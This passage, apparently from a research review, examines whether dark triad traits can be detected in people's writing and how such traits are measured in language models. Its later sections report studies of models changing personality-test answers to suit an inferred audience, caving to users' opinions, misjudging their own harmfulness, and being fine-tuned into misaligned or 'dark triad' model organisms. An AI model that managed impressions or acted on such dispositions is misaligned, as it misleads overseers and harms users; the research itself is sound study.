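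In Le and colleagues' study, few anxiety words and many personal pronouns together accounted for 25% of the variance in psychopathy scores. This is far more than any marker of narcissism explains, but it would probably shrink in a new sample, because the researchers picked the best predictors from many categories in only 66 people. The psychopathy scores also weren't independent of the text, because assessors score the checklist partly from the same interview. A man may therefore get a higher score because he never sounds worried.

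Gawda (2021), in *The Differentiation of Narrative Styles in Individuals with High Psychopathic Deviate*, looked for combinations of features instead of single markers. The participants were 200 Polish men: 60 prisoners with antisocial personality disorder and high scores on a questionnaire scale for antisocial tendencies, 40 low-scoring prisoners, and 100 low-scoring men outside prison. Each man wrote three stories based on photographs, one each about love, hate and anxiety. Psychologists marked features such as emotion words, negations, self-references and absolute words like "never", and an algorithm sorted the men into six styles.

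Two of the styles went with high scores. One was long, emotional and digressive, with many self-references and absolute words. The other was reserved and repetitive and stayed on topic. If psychopathic people fall into such different groups, an average over all of them could hide both patterns.

The long style may partly result from story length, though. Gawda used raw counts, not percentages, so longer stories contained more of nearly everything, and the high-scoring prisoners' love stories averaged 36 words, compared with about 19 for the other men. Neither style identified individuals well. At the chosen cutoffs, they correctly flagged 76% and 79% of the high scorers but also flagged more than half of the low scorers.

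### Psychopathy in ordinary people's messages

The most detailed evidence on people who have never been to prison comes from Hancock, Woodworth and Boochever (2018), in *Psychopaths Online*. They gave a 64-item psychopathy questionnaire to 110 American students, 85 of them women. The students then supplied their 20 most recent text messages, 20 most recent emails and 15 Facebook posts and messages, and wrote two stories of about 100 words each, one about a good event in their lives and one about a bad event.

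The correlations with psychopathy scores were:

| Feature | Online messages | Stories written for the study |
|---|---|---|
| Swear words | .31 | −.04 |
| Anger words | .22 | −.03 |
| "You" | −.24 | −.09 |
| "I" | .05 | .01 |
| Conjunctions such as "because" | −.12 | −.07 |
| Basic needs | −.02 | .14 |
| Psychological distancing | .19 | .08 |
| Readability | −.32 | −.15 |

In a sample of 110, a correlation has to reach about .19 to be significant, so most of the patterns the researchers expected from the murderers' interviews didn't appear. The paper marks the .14 correlation for basic needs as significant, apparently because the analysis counted each student's two stories as separate observations.

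Swearing is the most promising marker in the table, but the confidence interval around .31 runs from about .13 to .47, and the counts are small. The students supplied just under 1,000 words of messages each, on average, and swear words made up 0.25% of their online language, or two or three swear words per student.

Swear words made up only 0.02% of the text in the stories, or roughly five words across all 220 stories, which is too few for any correlation to emerge. People probably write more politely when a researcher has asked for the text, and so leave out swear words that might have been informative.

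The past tense remained only as part of the "psychological distancing" index, which goes up with long words, articles and past-tense verbs, and down with "I", the present tense and discrepancy words. Yousaf and Kim's psychopathy formula shares several of these terms, but it adds discrepancy words where the index subtracts them, so at least one of the two must have the sign wrong.

The findings on "you" are also hard to interpret. Hancock, Woodworth and Boochever found that more psychopathic students used "you" less often, which they interpreted as a narcissistic lack of interest in other people. A year later, however, Holtzman and colleagues found that narcissists say "you" slightly more than others. Since narcissism and psychopathy often occur together, the two tendencies could cancel out in the same person.

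Other studies do support the link with swearing and hostility. Hancock, Woodworth and Boochever describe two of them. Sumner and colleagues found in 2012 that Twitter users high in psychopathy or Machiavellianism used more swear words and anger words. Bogolyubova and colleagues found in 2018 that male Facebook users high in psychopathy wrote more aggressive and insulting posts.

### Swearing by people's own account

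Garcia (2020), in *How "dirty" is the Dark Triad?*, surveyed 1,000 Americans online, who rated how often they used each of 30 swear words and answered a 12-item dark triad questionnaire. Self-reported swearing correlated at .31 with Machiavellianism, .28 with psychopathy and .16 with narcissism. People high in Machiavellianism or psychopathy also found the words slightly less offensive.

The correlation for psychopathy is close to the one in the students' messages, but it relies on self-reported swearing. Someone willing to tell a survey that morality doesn't concern them may also be more willing to admit that they swear, which would produce a correlation even if they swore no more than anyone else. For narcissism, the correlation was much higher with self-reports (.16) than with counts in actual text (.03).

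Swearing also doesn't distinguish between the traits. Garcia compared people high in only one dark trait with people low in all three. Each single-trait group reported more swearing, by about a quarter to a third of a standard deviation. A high swearing rate may therefore be a weak sign of a disagreeable character in general, but the evidence doesn't support calling it a marker of psychopathy in particular.

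### Why Machiavellianism is hard to find

Machiavellianism has the least evidence of the three traits. *Does Facebook activity reveal your dark side?* describes a LIWC analysis of social network language from 130 people. People higher in Machiavellianism tended to use more "I" words and more negative emotion words, and to score higher on "clout", LIWC's measure of confident, high-status language. The link with "I" was stronger in men. It is slightly odd that "I" words and clout were both higher, because LIWC's clout score normally falls as "I" becomes more frequent.

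With 130 people and dozens of LIWC categories, a few correlations will look significant by chance, so the paper's closing suggestions to managers about whom to recruit and promote seem premature. The finding about negative emotion fits the Machiavellianism formula, but Cerulli and colleagues' null result with Reddit users is a reason to doubt that the formula works.

In *Validation of Two Short Personality Inventories Using Self-Descriptions in Natural Language*, Garcia, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) asked 2,373 people to describe their personality in ten words and to complete the SD3. They gave each word an embedding of 512 numbers, based on the contexts in which it appears in a very large collection of English text. Then they trained a regression to predict SD3 scores from the ten words and tested it on people left out of the training data.

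Predicted scores correlated at .35 with actual scores for both narcissism and psychopathy, but only at .19 for Machiavellianism. Predicted Machiavellianism correlated at least as well with actual psychopathy scores (.23).

The results for individual words were similar. Narcissists called themselves "confident", "charismatic" or a "leader", and seldom "shy". People high in psychopathy more often chose "mean" or "angry", and less often "compassionate". Only six words were reliably related to Machiavellianism. People high in this trait used "kind", "caring" and "loving" less often and "aggressive" more often, but these four words were also related to psychopathy. The other two were "sarcastic" and "lazy", neither of which suggests a strategic person.

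These self-descriptions are closer to questionnaire answers than to ordinary writing. Someone who writes "confident" when asked about their personality has more or less answered a narcissism item. The correlations of .35 therefore don't mean the same words would reveal narcissism in someone's emails.

One explanation for the weak results is that Machiavellians adapt to their audience. An employee who befriends the boss's assistant before a promotion round might write warmly to the assistant, neutrally to the boss and contemptuously about both to a friend. On average, their emails could look ordinary. A total count discards the informative part, which is who gets the warm words and when. Some manipulation doesn't affect wording at all, such as forwarding a genuine complaint about a rival the day before the promotion decision.

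Psychopathic impulsiveness should be harder to hide, since people who act without thinking probably swear that way too. This would explain why Machiavellians report swearing as much as psychopaths do in an anonymous survey, but might swear less in public writing. To test this, researchers would have to compare messages the same Machiavellians send to different audiences. Even for psychopathy, the evidence on whether the audience matters is unclear. Hancock, Woodworth and Boochever found no statistical difference between email, text messages and Facebook in how strongly swearing was related to psychopathy, yet they write that hostile language was limited to private messages.

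But concealment can't explain everything, because the people in Garcia and colleagues' study were anonymous and had nobody to impress, and their words still predicted Machiavellianism poorly. A simpler possibility is that questionnaires don't separate Machiavellianism very well from psychopathy, which would leave little that is specific to Machiavellianism for words to predict. The shared words and the similar correlations with psychopathy scores both suggest this.

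### The markers and their retests

| Marker | Trait | First sample | Effect | Retest or comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More "I" | Narcissism | Raskin and Shaw: 48 people's monologues | Positive | r = .01 in 4,811 people |
| More swearing | Narcissism | Holtzman and colleagues: texts by 4,941 people | r = .03 | r = .16 for self-reported swearing |
| More "you" and sports words; fewer anxiety, tentative and perception words | Narcissism | Holtzman and colleagues: the same texts | All weaker than .10 | No independent retest known |
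| More words for bodily and material needs | Psychopathy | Hancock, Woodworth and Porter: 52 homicide offenders | About twice as many | Held in young offenders; absent in non-offenders and in students' messages |
| More "because" and "since" | Psychopathy | The same 52 offenders | Positive | Reversed in young offenders; r = −.12 in students' messages |
| More "uh" and "um" | Psychopathy | The same 52 offenders | Positive | Reversed in young offenders (r = −.51); no effect in students |
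| More past tense | Psychopathy | The same 52 offenders | Positive | Tested only within a distancing index: r = .19 in students' messages, .08 in their stories |
| Fewer anxiety words | Psychopathy | Le and colleagues: 66 offenders | 25% of variance, together with personal pronouns | Young offenders high in psychopathy used more fear words |
| More swearing | Psychopathy | Hancock, Woodworth and Boochever: 110 students' messages | r = .31 | r = −.04 in the same students' stories; r = .28 for self-reported swearing |
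| More "I" and negative emotion | Machiavellianism | *Does Facebook activity reveal your dark side?*: 130 people | Positive | No direct retest known |
| More swearing | Machiavellianism | Garcia: survey of 1,000 people | r = .31, self-reported | Same direction in an earlier study of tweets |

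## How well text predicts dark traits when the prediction is tested

Most of the markers in the table are too weak to use alone, but a program could add up hundreds of them. With hundreds of markers and only a few hundred people, the program will always find some combination that fits those people but may not work for others. A fair test therefore builds the prediction on one set of people and tries it on another.

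In the best-documented test, which used Twitter, predicted and actual dark-trait scores correlated at about .25. That is better than chance, but most judgements about individuals would still be wrong. A later study of Reddit users found no reliable link between their dark traits and their language.

### Adding up hundreds of features

In 2012, Sumner and colleagues compared the profiles and language of 2,927 Twitter users with their answers to dark triad and Big Five questionnaires. They invited outside data scientists to write the prediction algorithms. The models had some predictive value, but Sumner and colleagues did not think they were accurate enough to judge an individual. They suggested that such models might still show whether antisocial traits were becoming more common in a large population. They also worried about unregulated screening of people through their social media.

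*Studying the Dark Triad of Personality through Twitter Behavior* (Preoţiuc-Pietro, Carpenter and colleagues, 2016) shows in more detail what predicts each trait. The researchers gave 2,093 Americans a 12-item questionnaire called the Dirty Dozen, with four statements for each trait, and asked for their Twitter names. Of these, 863 supplied a valid public account, and 491 had written enough to analyse, with about 537,000 tweets between them.

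The researchers split the users into ten groups, trained a model on the other groups and predicted the scores of the one they had left out, then repeated this for each group. They also removed the effects of age and gender from the trait scores beforehand. Young people and men tend to score higher, so a model could otherwise look accurate just by recognising young men. The correlations between predicted and actual scores were:

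| Features | Number | Narcissism | Machiavellianism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIWC categories | 64 | .146 | .091 | .245 |
| Clusters of related words | 200 | .225 | .211 | .205 |
| Emotion word lists | 10 | .164 | .020 | .201 |
| Profile picture | 18 | .040 | .012 | .044 |
| Account statistics, such as followers | 12 | .087 | .014 | .002 |
| Form of tweets, such as length and links | 10 | .136 | .018 | .123 |
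| All of these together | 314 | .247 | .248 | .249 |

LIWC alone predicted psychopathy about as well as all 314 features did, but it explained less than 1% of the variance in Machiavellianism. When the researchers held the other two traits constant, no LIWC category correlated with narcissism or Machiavellianism, so formulas built from LIWC categories have little basis for measuring either trait.

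The clusters helped more, but some of their links to the traits are hard to explain. Psychopathy was associated with words about fights and crime, as one might expect, but also with words about trains, the weather and scientific research. Machiavellianism was associated with only two clusters, one about driving and one about thanking people. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues acknowledge that driving has no theoretical connection with Machiavellianism, and suggest that thanking people could be a way of building social capital.

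Both correlations could also be due to chance. They were about .10, and if 200 clusters were all unrelated to Machiavellianism, around five would still correlate with it at least that strongly in a sample of 491 people. The researchers list both clusters as significant at the 1% level, but in a sample that size, significance at that level requires a correlation of about .12.

In *The dark side of Facebook*, Garcia and Sikström applied a similar approach to the status updates of 304 people. The content of the updates predicted psychopathy and narcissism but not Machiavellianism. People high in psychopathy or narcissism wrote odder and more negative updates.

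### What a weak correlation is worth

Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues suggest that a site could spot potentially abusive trolls by monitoring its users' psychopathy, or recognise duplicitous statements by measuring Machiavellianism. A correlation of .25 is not much use for either purpose, though it is respectable by the standards of the field. They note that psychological variables rarely correlate with behaviour above .30 to .40.

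Suppose a site flags the 10% of its users with the highest predicted psychopathy. If predicted and actual psychopathy scores both follow a bell curve and correlate at .25, 19% of the flagged users will be in the top tenth for actual psychopathy, compared with 10% if the site picked users at random. Even the correctly flagged users might never have abused anyone, so a site that wants to find abusive users can look for abusive behavior instead.

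Single markers usually do worse, with correlations of .10 or less. Someone in the top tenth on such a marker has about a 13% chance of being in the top tenth on the trait.

Weak correlations are also hard to establish in the first place. The power of a study is its chance of detecting an association that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. For a correlation, the number of people they need is roughly:

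n = 3 + ((1.96 + 0.84) ÷ arctanh r)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power target. Because arctanh(r) is close to r when r is small, halving a small correlation roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

| r | Variance in common | People needed for 80% power | Chance of being in the top tenth on the trait, given the top tenth on the marker |
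|---|---|---|---|
| .10 | 1% | about 780 | 13% |
| .25 | 6% | about 120 | 19% |
| .50 | 25% | about 30 | 32% |

Most of the studies of psychopathic language had between 26 and 200 participants. If the true correlations are around .10, those studies had little chance of finding them.

Sumner and colleagues' idea of tracking whole populations is more realistic, because individual errors partly cancel out in an average. If two populations differed in psychopathy by half a standard deviation, a model with an r of .25 would need texts from about 1,000 people in each to detect the difference with 80% power, and a marker with an r of .10 would need about 6,300. But averaging only removes errors that differ from person to person. If an election or a war makes everybody write more angrily, the average score will rise even if nobody's character has changed.

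### A test on Reddit users

Cerulli and colleagues tested existing text measures on people outside the samples used to develop them. They recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, and collected their Reddit comments with their consent. Of the 331 people who linked an account, 171 met the minimum of 50 comments and 1,500 tokens (words and punctuation marks). The researchers rejected 56 of these for rushing through the questionnaire or failing its attention checks, and one never submitted it.

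The remaining 114 people had written 56,892 comments, about 500 each. Each person's comments came to roughly 19,000 tokens, about twenty times as much text as each student supplied in *Psychopaths Online*, so the results can't be due to short texts.

The participants answered 42 questions about four dark traits: calculating psychopathy (which here includes Machiavellianism), grandiose entitlement, sadism, and rage when others withhold recognition. On a separate scale, they reported how often they had trolled strangers in the past five years. They also reported how often they posted uncivil comments and were targeted by them.

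The researchers computed 219 features from the comments. These included 118 LIWC categories, automated ratings of toxicity, measures of emotion, irony and moral language, and the three formulas that Borghi and Ratcharak had used on Amazon reviews. When several features were nearly interchangeable, the researchers kept one, which left 154.

None of the features correlated significantly with any dark trait after correction for the number of tests. The psychopathy formula correlated at −.03 with calculating psychopathy and at −.12 with sadism. The narcissism formula correlated at −.04 with entitlement and at .01 with rage.

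The Machiavellianism formula did best, with a correlation of .18 with calculating psychopathy. But it correlated about as strongly with sadism (.17) and rage (.20), so even if these weak associations are real, the formula doesn't distinguish Machiavellianism from related traits. The correlations fit the earlier suspicion that it mostly measures negative tone.

The text measures did detect hostile behaviour. People who said they often posted uncivil comments wrote more toxic comments (ρ = .34) and used more negative-tone words (.35). People who said they were often the target of incivility also wrote more toxic comments (.32). Those high in calculating psychopathy were more likely to admit to posting uncivil comments (.34).

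These results can be consistent with each other. Suppose psychopathy affects the toxicity of people's writing only by making them more inclined to post uncivil comments. The expected correlation between psychopathy and toxicity is then the product of the two links, .34 × .34, or about .11. A sample of 114 is much too small to reliably detect a correlation that small.

Cerulli and colleagues similarly suggest that dark traits affect online behaviour indirectly, and that the effect depends on the situation, such as whether someone feels anonymous and expects no consequences. They also suspect that more strategic traits show in how someone persuades or argues, which word counts would miss.

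### Testing hundreds of words at once

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no real association. At the usual threshold of p = .05, about one in 20 tests of unrelated variables will look significant.

Pairing 118 LIWC categories with five scales (the four dark traits and trolling) gives 590 possible tests, and about 30 would be significant by chance. Dropping the 12 near-duplicate LIWC categories still leaves 530 tests and about 27 false positives. A researcher who published only those 27 could probably explain most of them. LIWC has categories for anger, death, money, sex and power, and it is easy to invent a reason why a psychopath would use more or fewer words of each kind.

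The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Cerulli and colleagues used it for their main questions. Comparing three formulas with five scales gives 15 tests, so each needs a p-value below .0033. Without the correction, 15 independent tests have a 54% chance of producing at least one false positive. One correlation in the study passed the uncorrected threshold, the .20 between the Machiavellianism formula and rage, but it would have needed to be about .27 to pass the corrected one.

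The Bonferroni correction becomes very strict with hundreds of tests, so the researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for the LIWC categories. It limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. The procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies each by the number of tests and divides by its rank.

The strongest LIWC correlation, between negative tone and admitting to uncivil comments, had a p-value of .00011. The published figures imply about 330 tests in that group of categories, so the corrected value is .00011 × 330 ÷ 1, or .036. The second strongest, between words expressing certainty and being a target of incivility, has a corrected value of .00034 × 330 ÷ 2, or .056. Only three LIWC correlations met the researchers' lenient threshold of .10 for corrected values, and none of them involved a dark trait.

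Cerulli and colleagues argue that this explains much of the conflict with earlier research, because earlier studies linking LIWC categories to the dark triad used uncorrected significance thresholds. They also point out that nearly all of the narcissism correlations Holtzman and colleagues found in almost 5,000 people are no longer significant under a strict correction.

### How much the null result rules out

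The sample of 114 people may have been too small to detect weak correlations. The researchers calculated that the tests of their main questions had 80% power only for correlations of about .31 to .34, depending on the number of comparisons. A formula with a true correlation of .10 with a trait would have passed the corrected test only about 3% of the time, and one as good as the Twitter model, at .25, about 40% of the time.

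For the LIWC categories, the researchers used a simulation to estimate that they would detect about 80% of real correlations of .30. That estimate is probably optimistic, because they assumed that a quarter of the correlations were real. If fewer are real, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure becomes stricter and misses a larger share of them.

The study therefore provides little evidence about whether weak associations exist, but it limits how strong they could be. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation between the psychopathy formula and calculating psychopathy runs from about −.21 to .16. For the narcissism formula and entitlement, it runs from about −.23 to .14. Acquaintances' ratings correlate at least twice as strongly with questionnaire scores, so even at the upper limits of these intervals, the formulas would be a poor substitute for those ratings.

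Cerulli and colleagues also warn that the questionnaire and the formulas divide the dark traits differently. The questionnaire measures controlled, strategic psychopathy, whereas the formula is meant to capture the impulsive, antisocial kind. This is a reasonable defence of the psychopathy formula, and somebody should test it against the SD3. The defence is weaker for narcissism, because a scale about whether people deserve special treatment is close to what the formula is supposed to measure.

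The participants' low scores may also have made the traits harder to predict from text. On a six-point scale, they averaged about 1.3 for sadism and 1.8 for calculating psychopathy, and the men scored between 0.3 and 0.7 standard deviations below the men in the questionnaire's validation samples. When few people score high, there is less variation for a text measure to detect. Some participants may also have been darker than they admitted. Hedrih (2026), in *The link between dark personality traits and online toxicity is more nuanced*, adds that larger samples and other sources of text might give different results.

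### The Big Five as a comparison

*The kernel of truth in text-based personality assessment* (Koutsoumpis, Oostrom and colleagues, 2022) pooled 31 samples to test how 52 LIWC categories relate to the Big Five. With 85,724 people in total, small sample size is not a problem. For self-reported traits, the strongest correlations were between .08 and .14. All 52 categories together explained 5.1% of the variance on average, equivalent to a correlation of about .23. This is close to the .25 from Twitter, even though the traits, features and samples were different.

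The supplement to *The Kernel of Truth in Text-Based Personality Assessment* reports correlations for individual word categories, which give a rough idea of which dark-trait markers might hold up. Less agreeable people used more anger words (r = −.11 with agreeableness), more swear words (−.09) and fewer positive-emotion words (.09). Less conscientious people also swore more (r = −.10 with conscientiousness). Agreeableness and conscientiousness are the two Big Five traits that are lowest in psychopathic people.

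The other terms in the psychopathy formula did much worse. Past tense, present tense, discrepancy words and "I" all had correlations with agreeableness between −.01 and .01. Low agreeableness isn't the same as psychopathy, so the terms could still be useful. But past-tense words supplied most of the coffee-machine note's psychopathy score, and it would be surprising if they indicated callousness but were unrelated to agreeableness.

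LIWC categories predicted observers' ratings of personality far better than they predicted self-reports. The strongest correlations with observers' ratings ranged from .18 to .39, and the categories together explained 38.5% of the variance, but these figures come from only a handful of studies. Of the 260 possible category-trait pairs, 20 were correlated in both self-reports and observers' ratings.

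One explanation is that observers rely heavily on words, including words that have little to do with what someone is like. For example, they rate a person who swears as disagreeable because swearing sounds disagreeable. Another is that observers notice things people don't admit about themselves, in which case the weak correlations with self-reports understate how well text predicts the traits. This second possibility matters more for dark traits, because people have more reason to hide being manipulative than being shy. Researchers would need an independent record of behavior, such as complaints from colleagues, to separate the two explanations.

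### Letting a language model read the text

ChatGPT 4 roughly matched older methods of predicting personality from text in *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, without any training for the task. A language model that reads whole sentences could have done better if word counting is part of the problem. Its best correlations with people's Big Five scores were .25 to .29, compared with averages of .26 to .30 and .29 to .40 in earlier meta-analyses of computer predictions from text. The confidence ChatGPT 4 stated was a poor guide to its accuracy.

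In *PsyTEx*, Bhandarkar, Wilson and colleagues (2025) had five language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, estimate the dark triad scores of more than 1,100 people from their writing. The typical error was about 1 point for narcissism, 1.6 to 2.0 for Machiavellianism and 2.1 to 2.5 for psychopathy. If the scores ran from 1 to 5, as is common, the typical error for psychopathy was larger than the 2-point maximum error from guessing 3 for everyone. In one example, ChatGPT took a sentence that reads like an expression of gratitude as evidence of narcissism.

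Bhandarkar and colleagues also asked each model which passages were relevant to a trait, deleted them and had the model score the remaining text. Deleting informative passages should have increased the errors, but for psychopathy the errors shrank in all five models. The passages may have misled the models, or the models may have guessed lower when they had less text, which would usually reduce the error because most people score low on psychopathy.

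In *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, prompts that included linguistic and psychological cues for each Big Five trait reduced unusable answers but biased the models toward saying that a trait was present. All of these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may infer traits from text more accurately. But they can't detect a trait that leaves no sign in the text, and none of these studies shows how much sign psychopathy or Machiavellianism usually leaves.

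## What counts as a dark trait in a language model

Researchers validate a word marker in people by comparing it with questionnaire scores. A language model can answer the same questionnaire, but its answers may not reliably predict how it treats users. Researchers can also put the model in test situations and record what it does, or ask readers what impression its answers make. These measures often disagree, so researchers have to decide what a marker is supposed to indicate before testing it on models.

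### Early questionnaire scores

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Psychological Safety of Large Language Models*, gave the SD3 to five models. The order of the answer options can affect a model's choice, so they presented every statement with the options in all 120 orders and sampled three answers for each order. They averaged the answers for each trait, so the scores range from 1 to 5. The human averages come from ten studies with 7,863 participants.

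| | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.13 | 3.02 | 2.93 |
| InstructGPT | 3.54 | 3.49 | 2.51 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.26 | 3.34 | 2.13 |
| GPT-4 | 3.19 | 3.37 | 1.85 |
| Llama-2-chat-7B | 3.31 | 3.36 | 2.69 |
| Human average | 2.96 | 2.97 | 2.09 |

Li and colleagues write in their abstract that all the models scored above the human average, but GPT-4 scored below it on psychopathy. GPT-3 had the highest psychopathy score, though its answers may not have meant much. All three of its scores are within 0.13 of 3, which is what a program would average on every trait if it picked answers at random. A program that always picked the first option would also average 3, because the researchers shuffled the options.

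Models also tend to agree with statements whatever their content. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (Popa, Cola and colleagues, 2026) notes that some agree both that they are extroverts and that they are introverts. This tendency raises Machiavellianism scores the most. *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (2026) lists the SD3 statements, and three of the nine narcissism statements are reversed but none of the Machiavellianism statements are. A model that answered "agree" to everything would score 4.0 on Machiavellianism, 3.6 on psychopathy and 3.3 on narcissism.

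Some of the Machiavellianism statements are also fairly innocent. For example, a cautious assistant could easily agree with the statement that it isn't wise to tell your secrets.

### Models under pressure to look good or bad

Popa and colleagues used a different test, TRAIT, designed for language models. It has about 1,000 items for each dark trait. Each item describes an everyday situation and offers four responses, two typical of people high in the trait and two typical of people low in it. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) quotes an extraversion item about how to restart a conversation with someone. One high-extraversion response is to stride over with a big smile and a high five, and one low-extraversion response is to join the person quietly. A model's score is the percentage of items on which it picks a high-trait response, so random answers would score about 50%.

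People who take personality tests sometimes "fake good" to get a job or "fake bad" to get a lighter sentence. To see whether models do something similar, Popa and colleagues gave the test to seven of them, including GPT-4.1, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, with five different introductions:

| Condition | What the introduction told the model |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Its answers are private and nobody will judge them |
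| Fake good, job | It is applying to work at a psychological treatment centre |
| Fake good, court | A court is assessing whether it is ready to return to society |
| Fake bad, job | It is applying to lead a restructuring that will hurt employees |
| Fake bad, court | After a serious incident, a court is choosing between harsh custody and clinical treatment |

None of these introductions told the model how to answer, so it had to infer which answers would help.

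With the neutral introduction, the models generally scored highest on Machiavellianism, lower on narcissism and close to zero on psychopathy. The treatment-centre job lowered Machiavellianism and narcissism in most models and psychopathy in all seven, although several already scored close to zero on psychopathy. The restructuring job raised Machiavellianism and narcissism in most models. The court scenarios had smaller and less consistent effects. The two fake-bad introductions raised psychopathy in some models and lowered it in others.

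Popa and colleagues also report an index of how consistently the answers moved in one direction. Their formula simplifies to:

Q = (a − b) ÷ (a + b + 1)

Here a is the number of items on which the model switched from a low-trait to a high-trait response, and b is the number on which it switched the other way. The index ranges from -1 to 1, but it is easy to misread as the size of the change. If ten of 1,000 answers changed and all became darker, Q would be .91, though the score rose by just one percentage point.

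In a follow-up experiment, the researchers explicitly told the models to make a bad impression. In the job version, they asked for a "ruthless strategic profile", and most models' Machiavellianism and narcissism scores rose by more than 70 percentage points. In the court version, they told the models to simulate severe psychological impairment, which had a smaller effect. GPT-4.1 often gave no usable answer, especially in the court version, with 37% to 61% of its responses missing or filtered.

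The 70-point rise mostly shows that the models follow instructions, since "ruthless" and "strategic" are close to a definition of Machiavellianism. Someone can be severely impaired without being callous, so the smaller rise in the court version doesn't mean the models were worse at faking there. The main experiment is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use questionnaires as a criterion, because if a job description is enough to change a model's score, the score depends on the situation as well as on the model. A developer who compares scores before and after fine-tuning should therefore at least use the same introduction both times.

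### Whether self-reports predict behaviour

Scores that change with the situation could still be useful if they predicted what the model does in that situation. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the Big Five and a questionnaire about self-control, but not with dark traits. Twelve models answered the questionnaires and then completed tasks that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. In the sycophancy task, for example, a model answered a moral dilemma and then saw it again with a user's contrary opinion, and the researchers recorded whether it changed its answer.

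About 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction that research on people predicts, compared with 50% expected by chance. Han and colleagues also told the models to adopt an agreeable persona. The models then rated themselves much more agreeable, but they gave in to users hardly more often.

Big Five self-reports may predict models' behaviour poorly partly because the traits are so broad. Even in people, broad traits rarely correlate above .20 with specific behaviours. Most of the same researchers used narrower questions in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han et al., 2026). They asked 11 models about their intentions for a particular task, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in a card game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, self-reports correlated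 with behaviour at .40 on average across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, compared with .07 at most for the Big Five. The .40 average is similar to what studies of people find.

Most of this agreement disappeared when the researchers asked the questions in one conversation and set the task in another. For honesty the correlation fell only from .67 to .53, but for sycophancy it fell from .47 to −.07. Only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation overall. In the sycophancy test, the models' self-reports were fairly similar in the two set-ups (.59), but their behaviour was not (−.02). The questions had probably influenced the behaviour they were supposed to predict. Users don't ordinarily give a model a questionnaire before making a request, so the correlations from separate conversations are the relevant ones.

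A model's self-reports don't always predict its behavior, even when the questions closely match that behavior. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) asked 25 models whether they agreed with statements about themselves and had them make choices in scenarios based on those statements. The self-reports predicted the choices poorly.

Another possible explanation is that questionnaires written for people ask models about the wrong things. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, therefore wrote 300 questions about habits that models are known for, such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers. He reduced the questions to five traits, including guardedness and verbosity. He also collected 2,500 answers to ordinary requests. Three language models rated all the answers for the same five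 traits, and 151 people rated a sample.

The models' self-reports correlated with the human ratings at only .09 on average (95% confidence interval −.07 to .18). The human ratings and the LLM judges' ratings correlated at .51, so they reflected some of the same differences between models. People rated guardedness more reliably than any other trait, yet the models' self-reports of guardedness correlated with those ratings at −.14, so asking a model how guarded it is seems to be a poor way to measure the trait.

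### Fine-tuned models that call themselves harmful

Self-reports did much better in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, by Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026). They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. Both datasets can cause emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. They then trained the resulting models on correct answers or secure code to reverse the effect. Including the three original models, they had 15 models to compare.

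The test of behaviour used 320 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Each model answered every prompt ten times, an LLM judge scored the answers, and only the worst answer to each prompt counted. The models also described themselves, for example by choosing between "harmless" and "harmful" or by giving a number. Across the 15 models, self-rated harmfulness correlated with judged harmfulness at ρ = .79.

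These results don't necessarily contradict the earlier ones. Han and colleagues looked for small differences in behaviour among ordinary models, whereas Vaugrante and colleagues had made some of their models much more harmful. The trivia models had an average harmfulness of .71 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the original models scored close to zero. A crude self-report could detect a change that large but miss a small one.

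The trivia models may also have rated themselves as more harmful simply because they had learned to give wrong answers, and "harmful" is the wrong answer to a question about a model that was harmless before. The code models, which were not trained to give wrong trivia answers, also rated themselves as more harmful, though much less so (.36, compared with .62 for the trivia models). Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that models may learn to describe themselves as misaligned without real introspection.

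Self-reports were less reliable after retraining. The retrained trivia models rated their own harmfulness at .14 on average. The largest model had become nearly harmless, with a judged score of .18, but the two smaller ones still averaged about .55. A developer who had only asked the models would have thought the problem was mostly fixed.

### Models fine-tuned on dark triad questionnaires

The most direct attempt to create dark models is *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, by Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026). They first gave 318 people the SD3, an empathy questionnaire and a set of tasks that included gambling games, moral dilemmas and opportunities to lie for money. Because of technical problems, only 277 of them had complete data.

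The researchers then tried to predict each person's SD3 scores from everything else they had measured. In people left out of the fitting, the predictions explained about 54% of the variance in psychopathy and 26% in Machiavellianism. For narcissism the figure was −9%, so the predictions were worse than guessing the average for everyone. The psychopathy prediction used only two empathy scales, gender and age, and none of the tasks. So even in people, most of this success came from using one questionnaire to predict another.

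For the second study, Lulla and colleagues fine-tuned seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on statements from older questionnaires, with 36 about Machiavellianism, 40 about narcissism and 64 about psychopathy. Each training example paired a question about how the model would respond to a statement with the darkest possible answer, either "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree". The researchers reworded some statements so that each answer was the darkest one half of the time. For OpenAI's models, they had to drop 20 psychopathy statements that violated the company's usage policies.

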